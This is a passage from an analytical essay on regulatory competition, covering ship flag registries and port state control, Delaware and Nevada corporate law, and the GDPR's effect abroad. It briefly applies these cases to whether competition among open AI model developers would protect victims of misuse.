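The penalties fall heavily on the worst flags. Between 2023 and 2025, ships flying the ten flags now on the black list accounted for about 5 per cent of inspections, 20 per cent of detentions and 34 of the 45 bans.

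Panama, one of the largest registries in the world, is the best recent example of a registry reacting to a downgrade. After slipping to the grey list, it removed ships that were evading sanctions and set age limits, Lloyd's List reports. The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* adds that Panama tightened its screening of new ships and went after high-risk vessels before they reached Paris MoU ports. It lost about 5 per cent of its tonnage in the process and is now back on the white list.

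Port inspections don't fully explain this. American officials were also pressing Panama about the Iranian oil trade. And Panama's detention rate in Paris MoU ports was 5.4 per cent in 2025, slightly higher than the year before, so some of its recovery may just reflect worse years dropping out of the three-year count. Still, a registry that depends on fees turned away paying customers, which makes little sense unless a bad record had become expensive.

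Classification societies now face the same pressure. *Flag and Class* (Laursen, 2012) reported that the Paris MoU had introduced a separate list ranking them in 2012. From 2023 to 2025, inspectors blamed DNV, one of the biggest societies, for faults behind 26 detentions in 18,350 inspections. They blamed a group of small societies, listed together as "other", for faults behind 35 detentions in 342 inspections. If a society approves ships regardless of their condition, the resulting detentions go on its public record, and the owner who hired it gets a worse risk profile.

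Insurers have an interest in ship safety because they pay when a ship sinks or spills oil, but there is little direct evidence that they charge more for bad flags. Steamship Mutual's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2025 Published* (2026) shows one insurer passing the flag and society lists on to the shipowners it covers, which is much milder pressure than charging them more.

### Did ships get safer?

*Flagging standards* (DeSombre, 2006) is the main book-length study of the question. DeSombre finds that states, international organisations and other groups can offset the advantages of a lax flag by jointly excluding low-standard ships from the benefits of global trade. Open registries then come under pressure to raise their standards, while the traditional maritime states lower theirs somewhat when they create their own international registries. DeSombre calls this a race to the middle. *Racing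 to the Top . . . at Last* (Barrows, 2009) is more optimistic.

The records of the large open registries fit either view. In 2023 to 2025 the Bahamas had a detention rate of 2.5 per cent and Malta 2.8 per cent, about the same as Britain and Greece. The International Chamber of Shipping, the shipowners' trade body, scores flag states on 19 criteria. The five largest open registries each have at most one negative mark, according to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026). Shipowners have a reason to defend the registries they use, but the Paris MoU's figures are consistent with the table. The second registries make DeSombre's version more likely, because the traditional maritime countries would not have relaxed anything in a race to the top.

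It is harder to tell whether inspections caused the improvement. In *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008) analysed 4,080 Swedish records from 1996 to 2001. Among 874 repeat inspections, they found that an inspection reduced the number of faults reported at the next one by 63 per cent. Part of this large effect could be chance, because a ship that inspectors happen to catch at its worst will usually look better the next time, even if the owner does nothing unusual.

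The later study by Mejia and colleagues covered 42,071 inspections in Indian Ocean ports from 2002 to 2009. Ships again tended to improve between inspections, but particular faults persisted. A ship with a structural fault at one inspection was about 16 percentage points more likely to have one at the next. Faults in fire safety and living conditions were similarly persistent, while faults in certificates and management were less so. Old ships did worst, probably because repairing them is expensive. Owners seem to make the repairs that are cheap. The share of inspections ending in detention rose from 5.6 per cent in 2002 to 10 per cent in 2008.

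Nobody has shown well that fewer faults lead to fewer accidents, though they should. Mejia and colleagues point out that researchers struggle to connect an accident to an earlier inspection, and can't observe the accidents that an inspection prevented. They still believe that port state control played a major role in the general fall in accidents during the 2000s. The equivalent body for Asia and the Pacific goes further. In *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*, it treats the correlation between falling casualty and detention rates as proof that its inspections work, although better ship design or newer fleets could lower both rates.

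The detention rate in Paris MoU ports fell from 3.9 per cent in 2017 to 3.0 per cent in 2019, then rose to 4.2 per cent by 2025. Bans rose from 11 in 2023 to 19 in 2025. The Paris MoU found no single type of fault behind the increase and warns that shipping standards may be slipping. Most detained ships are detained only once, according to The Maritime Executive's *Preventable PSC Detentions are Increasing Across the Fleet*, so a few repeat offenders can't explain the increase. But inspectors target risky ships, so the rate can also rise when they get better at identifying them.

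Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2018 Published* recorded 14 flags on the black list, compared with 10 now. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that ships became safer, since a flag can also leave the list because its ships stop visiting these ports.

There is a good case that safety improved in the large open registries, but only a weak one that it improved across shipping as a whole. The large registries depend on owners who trade everywhere and need to avoid trouble in major ports such as Rotterdam, while a small registry can earn enough from ships that rarely go to those ports.

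### Reflagging for scrap

Port state control gives owners a reason to follow safety rules only while they plan to keep a ship in service, so it does not deter the owner of a ship on its way to the scrapyard.

Nearly all the large ships in Vuillemey's sample ended up on beaches in Bangladesh, India or Pakistan, where workers take them apart by hand. Several workers die each year, and toxic waste washes into the sea. A beaching yard pays the owner for the steel, while clean recycling costs the owner money. Since the end of 2018, large ships that fly an EU flag have had to go to approved yards, but an owner can avoid this rule by changing the ship's flag before scrapping it.

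The shipping company usually sells the old ship to a middleman called a cash buyer, who renames it, gives it a new flag and sends it to the beach to be broken up. The company can then say it didn't know where the ship was going. Vuillemey counts a flag as a "last-voyage flag" if the ship switched to it in the three months before it was broken up. None of the ships scrapped in 2005 had one, compared with 55 per cent of those scrapped in 2019. Palau, whose registry held less than 0.001 per cent of the world fleet, supplied 60 per cent of these flags in 2019.

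Ships at this point also move to flags with worse detention records and fewer ratified conventions, and the drop is far larger than in an ordinary change of flag. Being on a black list does little harm to a registry like Palau's in this trade, since its customers will never need to enter a strict port again. The trade harms workers and beaches in South Asia, and it lacks a gatekeeper. Bangladesh, India and Pakistan could refuse the ships, as China has done by banning imports of old vessels for scrap, but they would lose the business.

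### The sanctions-evading fleet

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, a large fleet of mostly old tankers has formed to carry oil in defiance of Western sanctions. This "shadow fleet" has about 1,000 tankers, or 15 to 20 per cent of the world total, according to an estimate in FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026). Many fly the flags of small states with few resources to supervise them. Others have no valid flag. They claim the nationality of a country that never registered them, or carry certificates from a fake registry.

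The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, listed 529 ships with false flags in April 2026. Ship & Bunker's *IMO Calls for Coordinated Action Against Fraudulent Ship Registries* (2026) adds that almost 40 countries had reported misuse of their flags, and that some countries without an international registry have found ships using their flags. By November the number had risen to 587, according to Schuler's *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (2026). Some of the rise could come from better reporting, because the IMO adds a ship only when someone informs it. But Kpler, a data company, also found a steep increase, from 157 ships at risk of using false flags in November 2025 to 354 in October 2026, according to FleetLeaks' *Maritime Risk Soars* (2026).

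In the Russian trade, by contrast, the number of shadow vessels with false flags fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 at the end of June 2026, according to figures from the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a think tank, in FleetLeaks' *Europe's Crackdown on False-Flagged Ships Yields Results* (2026). European and British authorities boarded and detained about 13 tankers in the first half of 2026. A ship without a valid nationality has no flag state to object when a foreign navy boards it, so a false flag offers poor protection once navies start checking.

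Many owners then registered under a real flag. CREA's *Russian flag refuge* (2026) counts 107 vessels that joined the Russian registry between January 2025 and June 2026, which helped it grow from 280 ships to 382. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Flagged Fleet Expands Amid Sanctions* (2026) notes that more than 80 per cent of the newcomers were already under sanctions. Russia wants its oil to reach buyers and doesn't need the registration fees. The oil revenue is worth far more to it than a good inspection record.

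Port state control can do little about this fleet because its main threat is to keep ships out of European ports, and sanctions have already done that. The Paris MoU reports that such ships may pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at a port, which puts them beyond its ordinary inspections. Exclusion raised standards among owners who wanted access to strict markets, but it gave owners no reason to comply once they had lost that access and still had buyers elsewhere. According to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025), the IMO's legal committee is working on guidelines for ship registration, but they will be voluntary.

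In 2026 the Caroline Bezengi, a 25-year-old tanker carrying 800,000 barrels of Russian crude, ran aground in a marine reserve off Oman. FleetLeaks estimates the clean-up cost at $200 million to $500 million. The company that owned the ship on paper had already dissolved, its flag state had suspended the registry for fraud, and no insurer has come forward to pay.

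## What happened to company law when firms could choose where to incorporate?

An American company can incorporate in any state, even one where it has no office or customers. The law of that state governs the company's internal affairs, mainly the duties directors owe to shareholders and what shareholders can do if directors breach them. The company must still obey the labour and pollution laws of the places where it has factories. The choice of state therefore covers less than a shipowner's choice of flag, but like that choice it requires little more than paperwork. Moving an existing company to another state also requires a shareholder vote.

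Most of the argument is about two duties of directors. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and pay attention before making decisions. The duty of loyalty forbids them to put their own interests ahead of the company's, for example by selling it their own land at an inflated price. States differ in how easily shareholders can sue when directors break these duties.

### How Delaware replaced New Jersey

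In the 1890s big companies preferred to incorporate in New Jersey, which let one company own shares in others and so made it easy to build large combinations. Delaware copied New Jersey's law in 1899 but remained well behind until 1913. That year New Jersey's governor, Woodrow Wilson, signed seven antitrust laws that made such combinations difficult, and companies began to incorporate in Delaware instead. New Jersey later repealed most of the new laws but did not regain the business. This suggests that a state could lose incorporations by tightening its rules while a neighbour kept the old ones.

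Delaware's present dominance is more recent. The share of American public companies incorporated there rose from about 35 per cent in 1980 to almost 60 per cent in 2010 (Eldar and Magnolfi, 2026, *Explaining Delaware's Dominance*).

Delaware earns a great deal from the businesses registered there. In May 2026 the state's official forecasters, DEFAC (2026), expected it to collect $1.34 billion in franchise tax from corporations that fiscal year and $575 million from partnerships and limited liability companies. With filing fees added and refunds subtracted, the total would be about $2.1 billion. The taxes alone supply roughly 27 per cent of the state's general revenue, based on totals in the State of Delaware's *Financial Overview*.

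Delaware has only about a million residents, so nearly all the shareholders of its companies live elsewhere. As in the earlier game between two jurisdictions, it gains a lot from attracting companies and bears almost none of the harm if its law lets managers cheat their investors. That seems likely to cause a race to the bottom, unless a state with bad law suffers in some other way.

### Would investors punish bad law?

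In 1974 William Cary, a law professor and former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued that states were in a race to the bottom, "with Delaware in the lead" (quoted in the epigraph to Barzuza 2026, *Nevada v. Delaware*). Managers largely decide where a company incorporates, so a state that wants incorporation fees will write laws that managers like.

Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that managers also have to raise money. If a state's law lets them siphon off 5 per cent of a company's earnings, investors who know this will pay about 5 per cent less for its shares, so the company will raise less by selling them. The low price also gives a bidder a reason to buy the company, reincorporate it in a state that protects shareholders better and fire the managers. Winter concluded that managers who want to keep their jobs will choose states that protect shareholders, and that states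 will have to offer those protections to earn incorporation fees.

Roberta Romano took the idea further by treating corporate law as a product. Delaware offers specialist judges, a large body of past decisions and a legislature that updates the law quickly. It also depends so heavily on incorporation fees that companies can trust it to maintain the product, whereas losing the same money would barely affect a large state's budget.

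Lucian Bebchuk accepted in 1992 that this works for many rules, but argued that it fails for those that shift a lot of value from shareholders to managers. The main example in *Does the Evidence Favor State Competition in Corporate Law?* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell, 2002) is takeover law. If a law that blocks takeovers lowered the share price of a $1 billion company by 3 per cent, a chief executive who owned 1 per cent of the company would lose $300,000. But if the law also protected a job that paid several million dollars a year, the chief executive would come out ahead, while the other shareholders would bear 99 per cent of the loss. The takeover threat that Winter described is also weakest here, because these laws block takeovers.

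### Are Delaware companies worth more?

If Winter and Romano were right, investors should value companies incorporated in Delaware more highly than similar companies incorporated elsewhere. Robert Daines tested this in *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (2001) using Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the book value of its assets. He compared companies from 1981 to 1996 and adjusted for size, profitability, industry and several other traits. Delaware companies were worth about 5 per cent more over the whole period. They were also more likely to receive takeover bids.

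The Delaware premium varied widely from year to year. Bebchuk and colleagues note that it was 12 per cent in 1986 and 5 per cent in 1987, then 4 per cent in 1991 and 12 per cent in 1992. The two lower figures were not statistically significant. Delaware law can't have improved and deteriorated that quickly. The companies that chose Delaware may have been of a kind that investors liked more in some years than in others.

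The effect also shrank when Guhan Subramanian refined the method. *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (Subramanian, 2002) put it at 2 to 3 per cent from 1991 to 1996 and found nothing significant afterwards. The published version (Subramanian, 2004) found it only among small companies in those years. Larger companies, 98 per cent of the sample by size, showed no effect in any year from 1991 to 2002. A later study, *Does Delaware Incorporation Affect Firm Value?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015), instead reports that companies incorporated outside their home state, including in Delaware, face a higher cost of raising money from shareholders.

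All these comparisons have a selection problem. If moving to Delaware added 5 per cent to a company's value, it is odd that so many companies did not move. They must have differed from the ones that did, and that difference could explain the gap in value. Measurable company and state characteristics do little to solve this problem, since Bebchuk and colleagues report that the company characteristics explained only 13 per cent of the variation in which companies chose Delaware. Studies of share prices around moves to Delaware usually find small gains, but companies tend to move when they have other news that could affect the price, such as a planned acquisition.

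Even a solid Delaware premium wouldn't show whether competition between states helps shareholders. If competition had pushed every state to shield managers from takeovers, a Delaware company could still be worth more than an Ohio one because Delaware has better judges. The real test would be to compare American corporate law with what it would be if states did not compete, which nobody can observe. Britain's takeover code, which Bebchuk and colleagues describe as far friendlier to bidders than any American state's law, shows that a different system is possible.

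### Do takeover laws attract companies?

Bebchuk and Cohen tried a more direct test by looking at which laws companies choose. From the mid-1980s, many states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder, and studies of share prices found that these laws either hurt shareholders or did nothing for them. If competition rewards good law, the states that passed these laws should have lost companies.

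Bebchuk and Cohen (2003), in *Firms' Decisions Where to Incorporate*, found that states with more antitakeover laws kept more of their local companies. They looked at where 6,530 public companies were incorporated at the end of 1999 and counted how many of the five standard types of antitakeover law each state had. They estimated that a state with all five kept 49 per cent of its local companies, and would have kept only 23 per cent with none. Massachusetts, Ohio and Pennsylvania had passed extreme laws that caused local share prices to fall, but Bebchuk and Cohen found no sign that companies avoided these states. Subramanian did find that companies avoided them, but the effect largely disappeared when Bebchuk and Cohen treated the different kinds of extreme law separately and adjusted for other traits of the states.

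Eldar and Magnolfi (2020), in *Regulatory Competition and the Market for Corporate Law*, reached nearly the reverse conclusion. They criticised the earlier study for comparing different states. California had no antitakeover laws and kept 22 per cent of its companies, while Indiana had all five types and kept 69 per cent. But California might lose companies to Delaware for reasons unrelated to takeovers. When they allowed for fixed differences between states, antitakeover laws were associated with keeping fewer companies.

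Eldar and Magnolfi also took account of how rarely companies reconsider where they are incorporated. A company that stays in Ohio after the law changes may not have thought about moving. In their model, each company therefore makes a deliberate choice only in some years, and they estimated how often from incorporation records for 1995 to 2013. Companies of average size and average ownership by institutions, such as pension funds, tended to avoid laws that protected managers. Large companies with many institutional investors avoided them more strongly. In the working-paper version, Eldar and Magnolfi estimated that Delaware would lose about 11 per cent of its market share and $35 million to $70 million a year if it adopted stronger antitakeover laws.

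This is decent evidence that investors exert some pressure on the choice of law, and Eldar and Magnolfi's objection to the earlier study is serious. But their figures come from a model of what companies would do if Delaware changed its statutes, and the statutes are a poor guide to how Delaware treats takeovers. Its judges already let directors use the "poison pill", which threatens to dilute a hostile bidder's stake by letting all other shareholders buy new shares at a discount. Bebchuk and colleagues argue that, given this defence, several standard antitakeover laws would add almost no protection against takeovers in Delaware.

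### Do states compete at all?

Kahan and Kamar (2002), in *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law*, argued that most states weren't trying to win companies from one another, although both sides in this dispute had assumed they were. As Barzuza summarises this line of research, most states had no specialist business court, used juries in company cases and seldom published the decisions. No state except Delaware charged a significant incorporation tax, and the money would have made little difference to most state budgets anyway. A company usually chose between Delaware and its home state, so Delaware had hardly any rivals, though it still had to keep the companies incorporated there.

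Mark Roe, another law professor, argued in 2003 that Delaware's real rival is the federal government. Congress can replace state corporate law on any subject, and has replaced parts of it, for example with rules on takeover bids in 1968 and on audit committees in 2002. Delaware therefore has to avoid decisions that would provoke federal intervention, particularly after a scandal. This threat could keep its standards up even without competition from other states, so the quality of Delaware law would be poor evidence for the benefits of such competition.

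If states hardly compete for incorporations, the strengths and flaws of Delaware's law are weak evidence of what competition does. Open models have more active rivals than Delaware had in 2002, and there is no government above them that can step in as Congress can with Delaware.

### Nevada and the sorting of companies

Nevada is the main exception to Kahan and Kamar's account. In 2001 it sharply reduced the liability of directors and officers, and it has kept adding protections for them since. Barzuza (2012) argued that Nevada was using its reputation as a lax regulator. The table, based on Barzuza's description, compares Nevada's rules with Delaware's before the 2025 reform.

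| Question | Delaware before 2025 | Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| Can directors escape liability for disloyalty? | No | Yes, unless there was intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law |
| Can shareholders of a public company inspect its records to support a lawsuit? | Often | Almost never |
| How do courts treat defences against a takeover? | They ask whether the defence was reasonable given the threat | They defer to the directors, unless the defence interferes with shareholders' votes |
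| Must directors seek the best price once a sale is inevitable? | Yes | No |

The first two rules reinforce each other. A shareholder in Nevada has to give specific facts showing intentional wrongdoing before a case can go ahead, but usually can't see the records that would contain those facts. One shareholder alleged that executives had set their own pay, taken about 42 per cent of the company's gross profits over several years and raised their combined stake from 9 to 54 per cent. The court dismissed the case because the shareholder had not shown wrongful intent.

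Nevada's defenders reply that lawsuits cost money too. McDonald Carano's *Response to Michal Barzuza's Draft Article Nevada v. Delaware* argues that Nevada and Delaware have made different trade-offs and that neither is necessarily wrong. Nevada's secretary of state has called the "no liability" label an academic exaggeration. Barzuza points out that the secretary's website offers companies a memo listing "Director Immunity from Lawsuits" among Nevada's advantages.

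Eldar and Magnolfi found that Nevada's growth up to 2013 came mainly from small companies with few institutional investors, and estimated that Nevada would lose companies if it adopted Delaware's laws. This could be Tiebout's sorting, with small companies that can't afford lawsuits picking a cheaper legal system while large ones pay for a stricter one. It could also be that the companies that most need supervision choose the state that supervises them least. Barzuza and David Smith found that Nevada companies more often used aggressive accounting and had to correct their reported earnings. Both explanations could be true, for different companies.

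The evidence on value depends heavily on what researchers compare. Eldar (2017), in *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value*, cites a study in which Nevada companies had a higher Tobin's Q than companies elsewhere, including Delaware. But selection affects this comparison as much as it affects the ones that favour Delaware. Studies that follow the same companies before and after Nevada changes its law are more informative, and these mostly find harm:

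- Donelson and Yust (2014), in *Litigation Risk and Agency Costs*, found that the 2001 law lowered the value of Nevada companies, especially those whose investors already had little protection. Operating results got worse, and companies corrected more accounting errors.
- Bennett, Stulz and Wang (2026), in *What are the Costs of Weakening Shareholder Primacy?*, studied a 2017 law that told Nevada's courts to stop following Delaware's. They compared Nevada companies with others over the two years before and the two years after. Tobin's Q fell by more than 4 per cent, and the fall was more than twice as large for big companies as for small ones. The companies also made worse acquisitions and paid their chief executives more.

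Bennett and colleagues also report that Nevada shares fell by 1.21 per cent, adjusted for market movements, on the day the law took effect. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because investors had known for months that the law was likely to pass and should have reacted earlier. The two-year comparison is more convincing, partly because the result holds when casino companies are excluded and among companies that gained little from the federal tax cut of the same year.

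These studies cover companies that were already incorporated in Nevada when the law changed, and they show that investors in such companies can lose when a state loosens its rules. They don't refute Eldar's view that lenient law can benefit some small companies, because a company that moved there later, knowing the law, might be better suited to it.

### The Tesla ruling and Delaware's response

In January 2024 a Delaware judge struck down the $56 billion pay package that Tesla had given Elon Musk. Musk told other companies to leave Delaware, and he reincorporated Tesla and SpaceX in Texas and several other businesses in Nevada. The Delaware Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025, after Tesla had left.

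Barzuza cites a count of 26 companies that tried to move from Delaware to Nevada in 2025, and seven that tried to move to Texas. Most companies that have left rely on the votes of a founder or another controlling shareholder. Eldar and Magnolfi suggest that investors in such companies often accept weaker rights in exchange for the founder's leadership, so the departures may be weak evidence of what ordinary companies want.

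Delaware changed its law anyway when its governor signed Senate Bill 21 (SB 21) on 26 March 2025. The law mainly concerns deals between a company and a shareholder who controls it, for instance when the controller sells the company another business. Courts used to examine many such deals for fairness. Under SB 21, a deal is generally safe from challenge if either an informed committee of disinterested directors or the disinterested minority shareholders approve it, though a controller who wants to buy out the minority needs both. According to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026), directors, officers and controlling shareholders are not liable for damages over a deal that meets the conditions. The law also limits which company records shareholders can inspect.

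The motive for SB 21 was unusually clear. Potter Anderson, the law firm that represented the state when a shareholder challenged SB 21, says the law passed amid concern that companies might leave, and that its supporters emphasised the need to protect franchise revenue. So this episode, like the competition between ship registries, meets both of Carruthers and Lamoreaux's conditions for a race. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld SB 21, including its application to earlier deals, on 27 February 2026 (Perla, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law*).

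In May 2025 Texas let companies opt into a version of Nevada's liability protection. Nevada responded to SB 21 the same month by extending its own protection to controlling shareholders.

The departures had cost Delaware very little money. According to WHYY's *Delaware Gov. Meyer touts incorporation growth, but hasn't released tax revenue data*, the largest corporations pay Delaware at most $250,000 a year. If all 33 companies in Barzuza's count had paid that much and left, the state would have lost about $8 million a year, or 0.4 per cent of its $2.1 billion. So Delaware was mostly reacting to companies that might leave later. New companies are probably the bigger concern, since most companies never move once they have chosen a state. According to figures Barzuza cites, Delaware's share of companies going public fell from 80 per cent to 62 per cent in 2025, when Nevada got 17 per cent.

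Barzuza thinks Delaware's response could lead more companies to leave. If its law becomes more like Nevada's, companies have less reason to pay for its expert judges. Large index funds, which compare shareholders' rights before they vote on a move, also have less reason to oppose one. As more companies left, Delaware would have to loosen its law again. This prediction is plausible, but Delaware's revenue doesn't show it yet. In May 2026 Delaware officials said the state had "turned a corner", according to Delaware Public Media (2026), though most of the new registrations were not corporations. DEFAC expected corporate franchise tax to stay almost flat through fiscal year 2028.

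There is not yet good evidence that SB 21 hurt shareholders. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Did SB21’s Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?* (2025) compared the returns of Delaware companies and other companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from the bill's introduction to its signing. The returns did not differ noticeably. But the comparison did not adjust for other differences between the companies, and investors may have expected the bill before it was introduced. The comparison also covered only large companies, which may be less exposed to abuse by a controlling shareholder than smaller ones.

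### Shareholders can bargain, but victims of AI misuse can't

Investors can at least read Nevada's law before they buy shares in a Nevada company, and they can offer less or buy something else. Chen, Li and Shen (2020), in *Litigation Risk and Debt Contracting*, found that after the 2001 law, lenders charged Nevada companies higher interest and set stricter loan conditions. Companies therefore bore some of the cost of the lenient law, which gave them a reason to care about it.

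Existing shareholders are in a weaker position, because they bought before the law changed or the company moved. They can vote, but a controlling shareholder can outvote them. TripAdvisor's move from Delaware to Nevada won approval even though only 5 per cent of its public shareholders supported it. Barzuza proposes requiring a majority of the other shareholders to approve such moves.

Someone whose bank account is emptied with the help of an open model has no such bargain with the developer. They never bought anything from the developer, had no vote on the release and may not know which model the thief used. The thief probably downloaded it for free, so no buyer pays less because of the harm to others. Winter's argument works only if the people who bear the harm also set the price. So the better results from corporate law are a poor reason to expect competition between open-model developers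 to protect outsiders. Courts could make developers pay damages for some of the harm, but the victim would first have to trace the model, and then perhaps sue a company in another country.

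## Did European data-protection law raise standards elsewhere?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, took effect on 25 May 2018. It lets people see, correct and delete the data that companies hold about them, and requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using that data. It is probably the most cited example of the Brussels effect. The effect is also easy to test here, because American federal law requires much less. In 2018 every American website with European visitors had to decide whether to give its American users the same rights.

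### How the EU gets leverage over foreign companies

The directive that the GDPR replaced applied to a foreign company only if it used equipment in the EU. The GDPR applies to any company anywhere that deliberately offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. It also applies to a company in the EU whose users are in Kenya or Brazil. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) explain in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* that a website falls outside the GDPR only if both it and its users are outside the EU.

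The maximum fine for breaking the rules, which used to be between €12,000 and €600,000 depending on the member state, also rose to €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the limit depends on worldwide turnover, a huge company can't reduce it by keeping its European business small.

The EU also strictly limits sending personal data to countries that protect privacy too little, as Schwartz and Peifer (2017) describe in *Transatlantic Data Privacy Law*. The European Commission can lift these limits for a country through an adequacy decision, which declares that the country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. Without one, companies usually have to rely on contracts with approved clauses, which a court may later find insufficient.

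Adequacy decisions work somewhat like the Paris MoU's lists of good and bad flags. They normally cover a whole country, so a weak national law inconveniences even companies that handle data carefully and gives them a reason to want a stronger one.

### Did other governments copy the GDPR?

The GDPR can raise standards abroad if other governments copy it, or if companies extend its protections to customers it doesn't cover. At first sight, copying seems very common. By March 2025, 172 countries had a data privacy law (Greenleaf 2025, *172 countries with data privacy laws*). An average of 3.3 countries a year have adopted one since Sweden passed the first in 1973, and 5.4 a year since 2020.

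These numbers are only weak evidence of European influence. Privacy laws began spreading 45 years before the GDPR took effect, and nobody knows how fast they would have continued to spread without it. The total also depends on what counts as a privacy law. Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey's *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*, written for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy workers, gives a much lower number. And the number of countries with a law doesn't measure how strict the laws are. Greenleaf concludes in *Global data privacy laws 2025* that revisions of existing laws now matter more than additional countries adopting their first.

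In some cases the influence is explicit. When Albania replaced its data-protection law in December 2024, it said the new one was meant to align with the GDPR. CEPA, a think tank that maps such laws, says countries follow the European model partly because they share Europe's concerns and partly to keep data flowing with Europe. Only the second motive depends on Europe's leverage. A government that shares Europe's concerns might have passed a similar law anyway and used the GDPR only as a template.

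*Global Data Privacy* (Schwartz, 2019) questions the common view that the EU spreads its privacy law unilaterally, through market power. The EU's 2019 adequacy decision for Japan supports that doubt, because Japan negotiated for it. As part of the deal, Japan adopted extra rules for personal data from the EU. These rules don't cover data that Japanese companies collect from Japanese people, so a government, like a company, can protect Europeans' data better than other people's.

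The United States has resisted longest. The EU's highest court struck down two special arrangements for sending data there, in 2015 and 2020, and the Commission approved a third in 2023. Congress still hasn't passed a general privacy law. According to *International U.S. data privacy laws and regulations you need to know*, 24 American states had passed their own by July 2026, but Europe's influence may not be the main reason. *Catalyzing Privacy Law* (Chander, Kaminski and McGeveran, 2019) describes California's law, which took effect in 2020, as a rival model for these states.

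A copied law also does little if nobody enforces it. Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it* reports on a study of online tracking in several jurisdictions. Where no regulator actively enforced a privacy law, most clearly in Brazil, websites tracked people about as much as they would with no law.

### What happened on websites outside the EU

Peukert and colleagues looked for a Brussels effect in what websites do rather than what they promise. When opened, a web page often contacts other companies' servers, for example to fetch an advertisement or count visitors. The researchers recorded these contacts for more than 110,000 websites from May 2017 to November 2018 and noted which of the servers set cookies, the small files used to recognise a visitor later.

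The researchers sorted the websites by the locations of their owners and visitors, then estimated how much the number of outside domains changed immediately after the GDPR took effect.

| Website's location | Visitors | Does the GDPR apply? | Outside domains contacted | Outside domains setting cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Outside the EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
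| Outside the EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The Brussels effect, shown in the last row, is statistically clear but small. Websites in that group had contacted about 15 outside domains on average, so the typical reduction was roughly a third of one domain.

It also didn't last. Within six months these websites were contacting more outside domains than before the GDPR. Their cookie use also returned to its old level, while websites covered by the law kept theirs lower. Cookie use fell again in all four groups after October 2018, but by then Apple's and Mozilla's browsers had started blocking many tracking cookies, which may explain the drop.

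Peukert and colleagues had no group of websites that the GDPR couldn't have affected, so they rely on the timing of the drop. Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal broke two months earlier and could have caused a similar change, but contacts with Facebook's servers fell much more after the GDPR took effect. Some of the websites in the last row may also have cut back because they weren't sure whether the law applied to them, since in 2018 it wasn't clear exactly when regulators would decide that a foreign website was targeting Europeans. That spillover would fade as the rules became clearer.

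### The same privacy policy can contain different rights

Studies of privacy policies seem to disagree about how far the GDPR spread. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), in *Filling the Void*, compared the policies firms showed to American and European users and found that 75 per cent of firms used the same policy for both. They think the cost of following different standards within one firm explains much of this. The sample covered 177 firms, and the best predictor of GDPR-style terms for Americans was a physical presence in the EU, according to *Catching Spills*, NYU Law's interview with the two researchers. Marotta-Wurgler suggests that European staff may persuade their American colleagues to take the law seriously. A European office can also bring more of a firm's activities under the law, so part of the effect may be legal caution.

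Frankenreiter (2022), in *Cost-Based California Effects*, found a much smaller effect. He collected the privacy policies of 693 popular websites every week from November 2017 to October 2019. American websites rewrote their policies in large numbers when the GDPR took effect, adding almost 20 per cent new text on average in the two weeks around that date. But the policies promised the new rights mostly to Europeans.

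For this part of the study, coders checked 150 American websites against nine requirements of the GDPR, such as telling users they can have their data erased. In October 2018, 52 websites met more than half the requirements for European users, but only 10 did for American users. The average scores were 3.0 out of 9 for Europeans and 1.2 for Americans. Websites based in the EU, which had to comply for all users, averaged 6.1.

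The two studies can be reconciled because they measure different things. Pinterest showed everyone the same policy, but it listed rights that only European users could exercise. This counts as a spillover in a study that tests for identical wording, while Frankenreiter counts it as unequal treatment. Equal treatment can also mean weak protection for everyone. In his sample, 92 of the 150 American websites did not favour Europeans, and at least 82 of those failed to meet more than half of the requirements for anyone.

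Frankenreiter also tested whether cost explains why some websites gave Americans the same rights as Europeans. Running two systems has fixed costs, which large companies can afford more easily, so small websites should have been the most likely to adopt one standard. But among the 70 American websites that strengthened their policies, the larger ones more often treated everyone equally. The sample is small, and websites with a higher share of European visitors were also somewhat more likely to treat everyone equally, as the cost theory predicts. Still, the result suggests that some large companies extended the rules for reasons other than cost, perhaps for their reputation.

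Both could be right, because Frankenreiter studied what websites promise and Peukert and colleagues studied what websites do. A website can easily offer the right to deletion only to Europeans. Removing an advertising company's code only for European visitors takes more work, so a small website may prefer to remove it for everyone. But Frankenreiter cites research by Dabrowski and colleagues showing that many websites use cookies differently for visitors from the EU.

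### Microsoft, Facebook and the newspapers that left

Large companies responded to the GDPR very differently. In May 2018 Microsoft announced it would extend the law's main rights to its consumer customers worldwide. It later offered the privacy controls required by California's law to all its American customers, according to CalMatters' *Is there going to be a nationwide policy on data privacy?*

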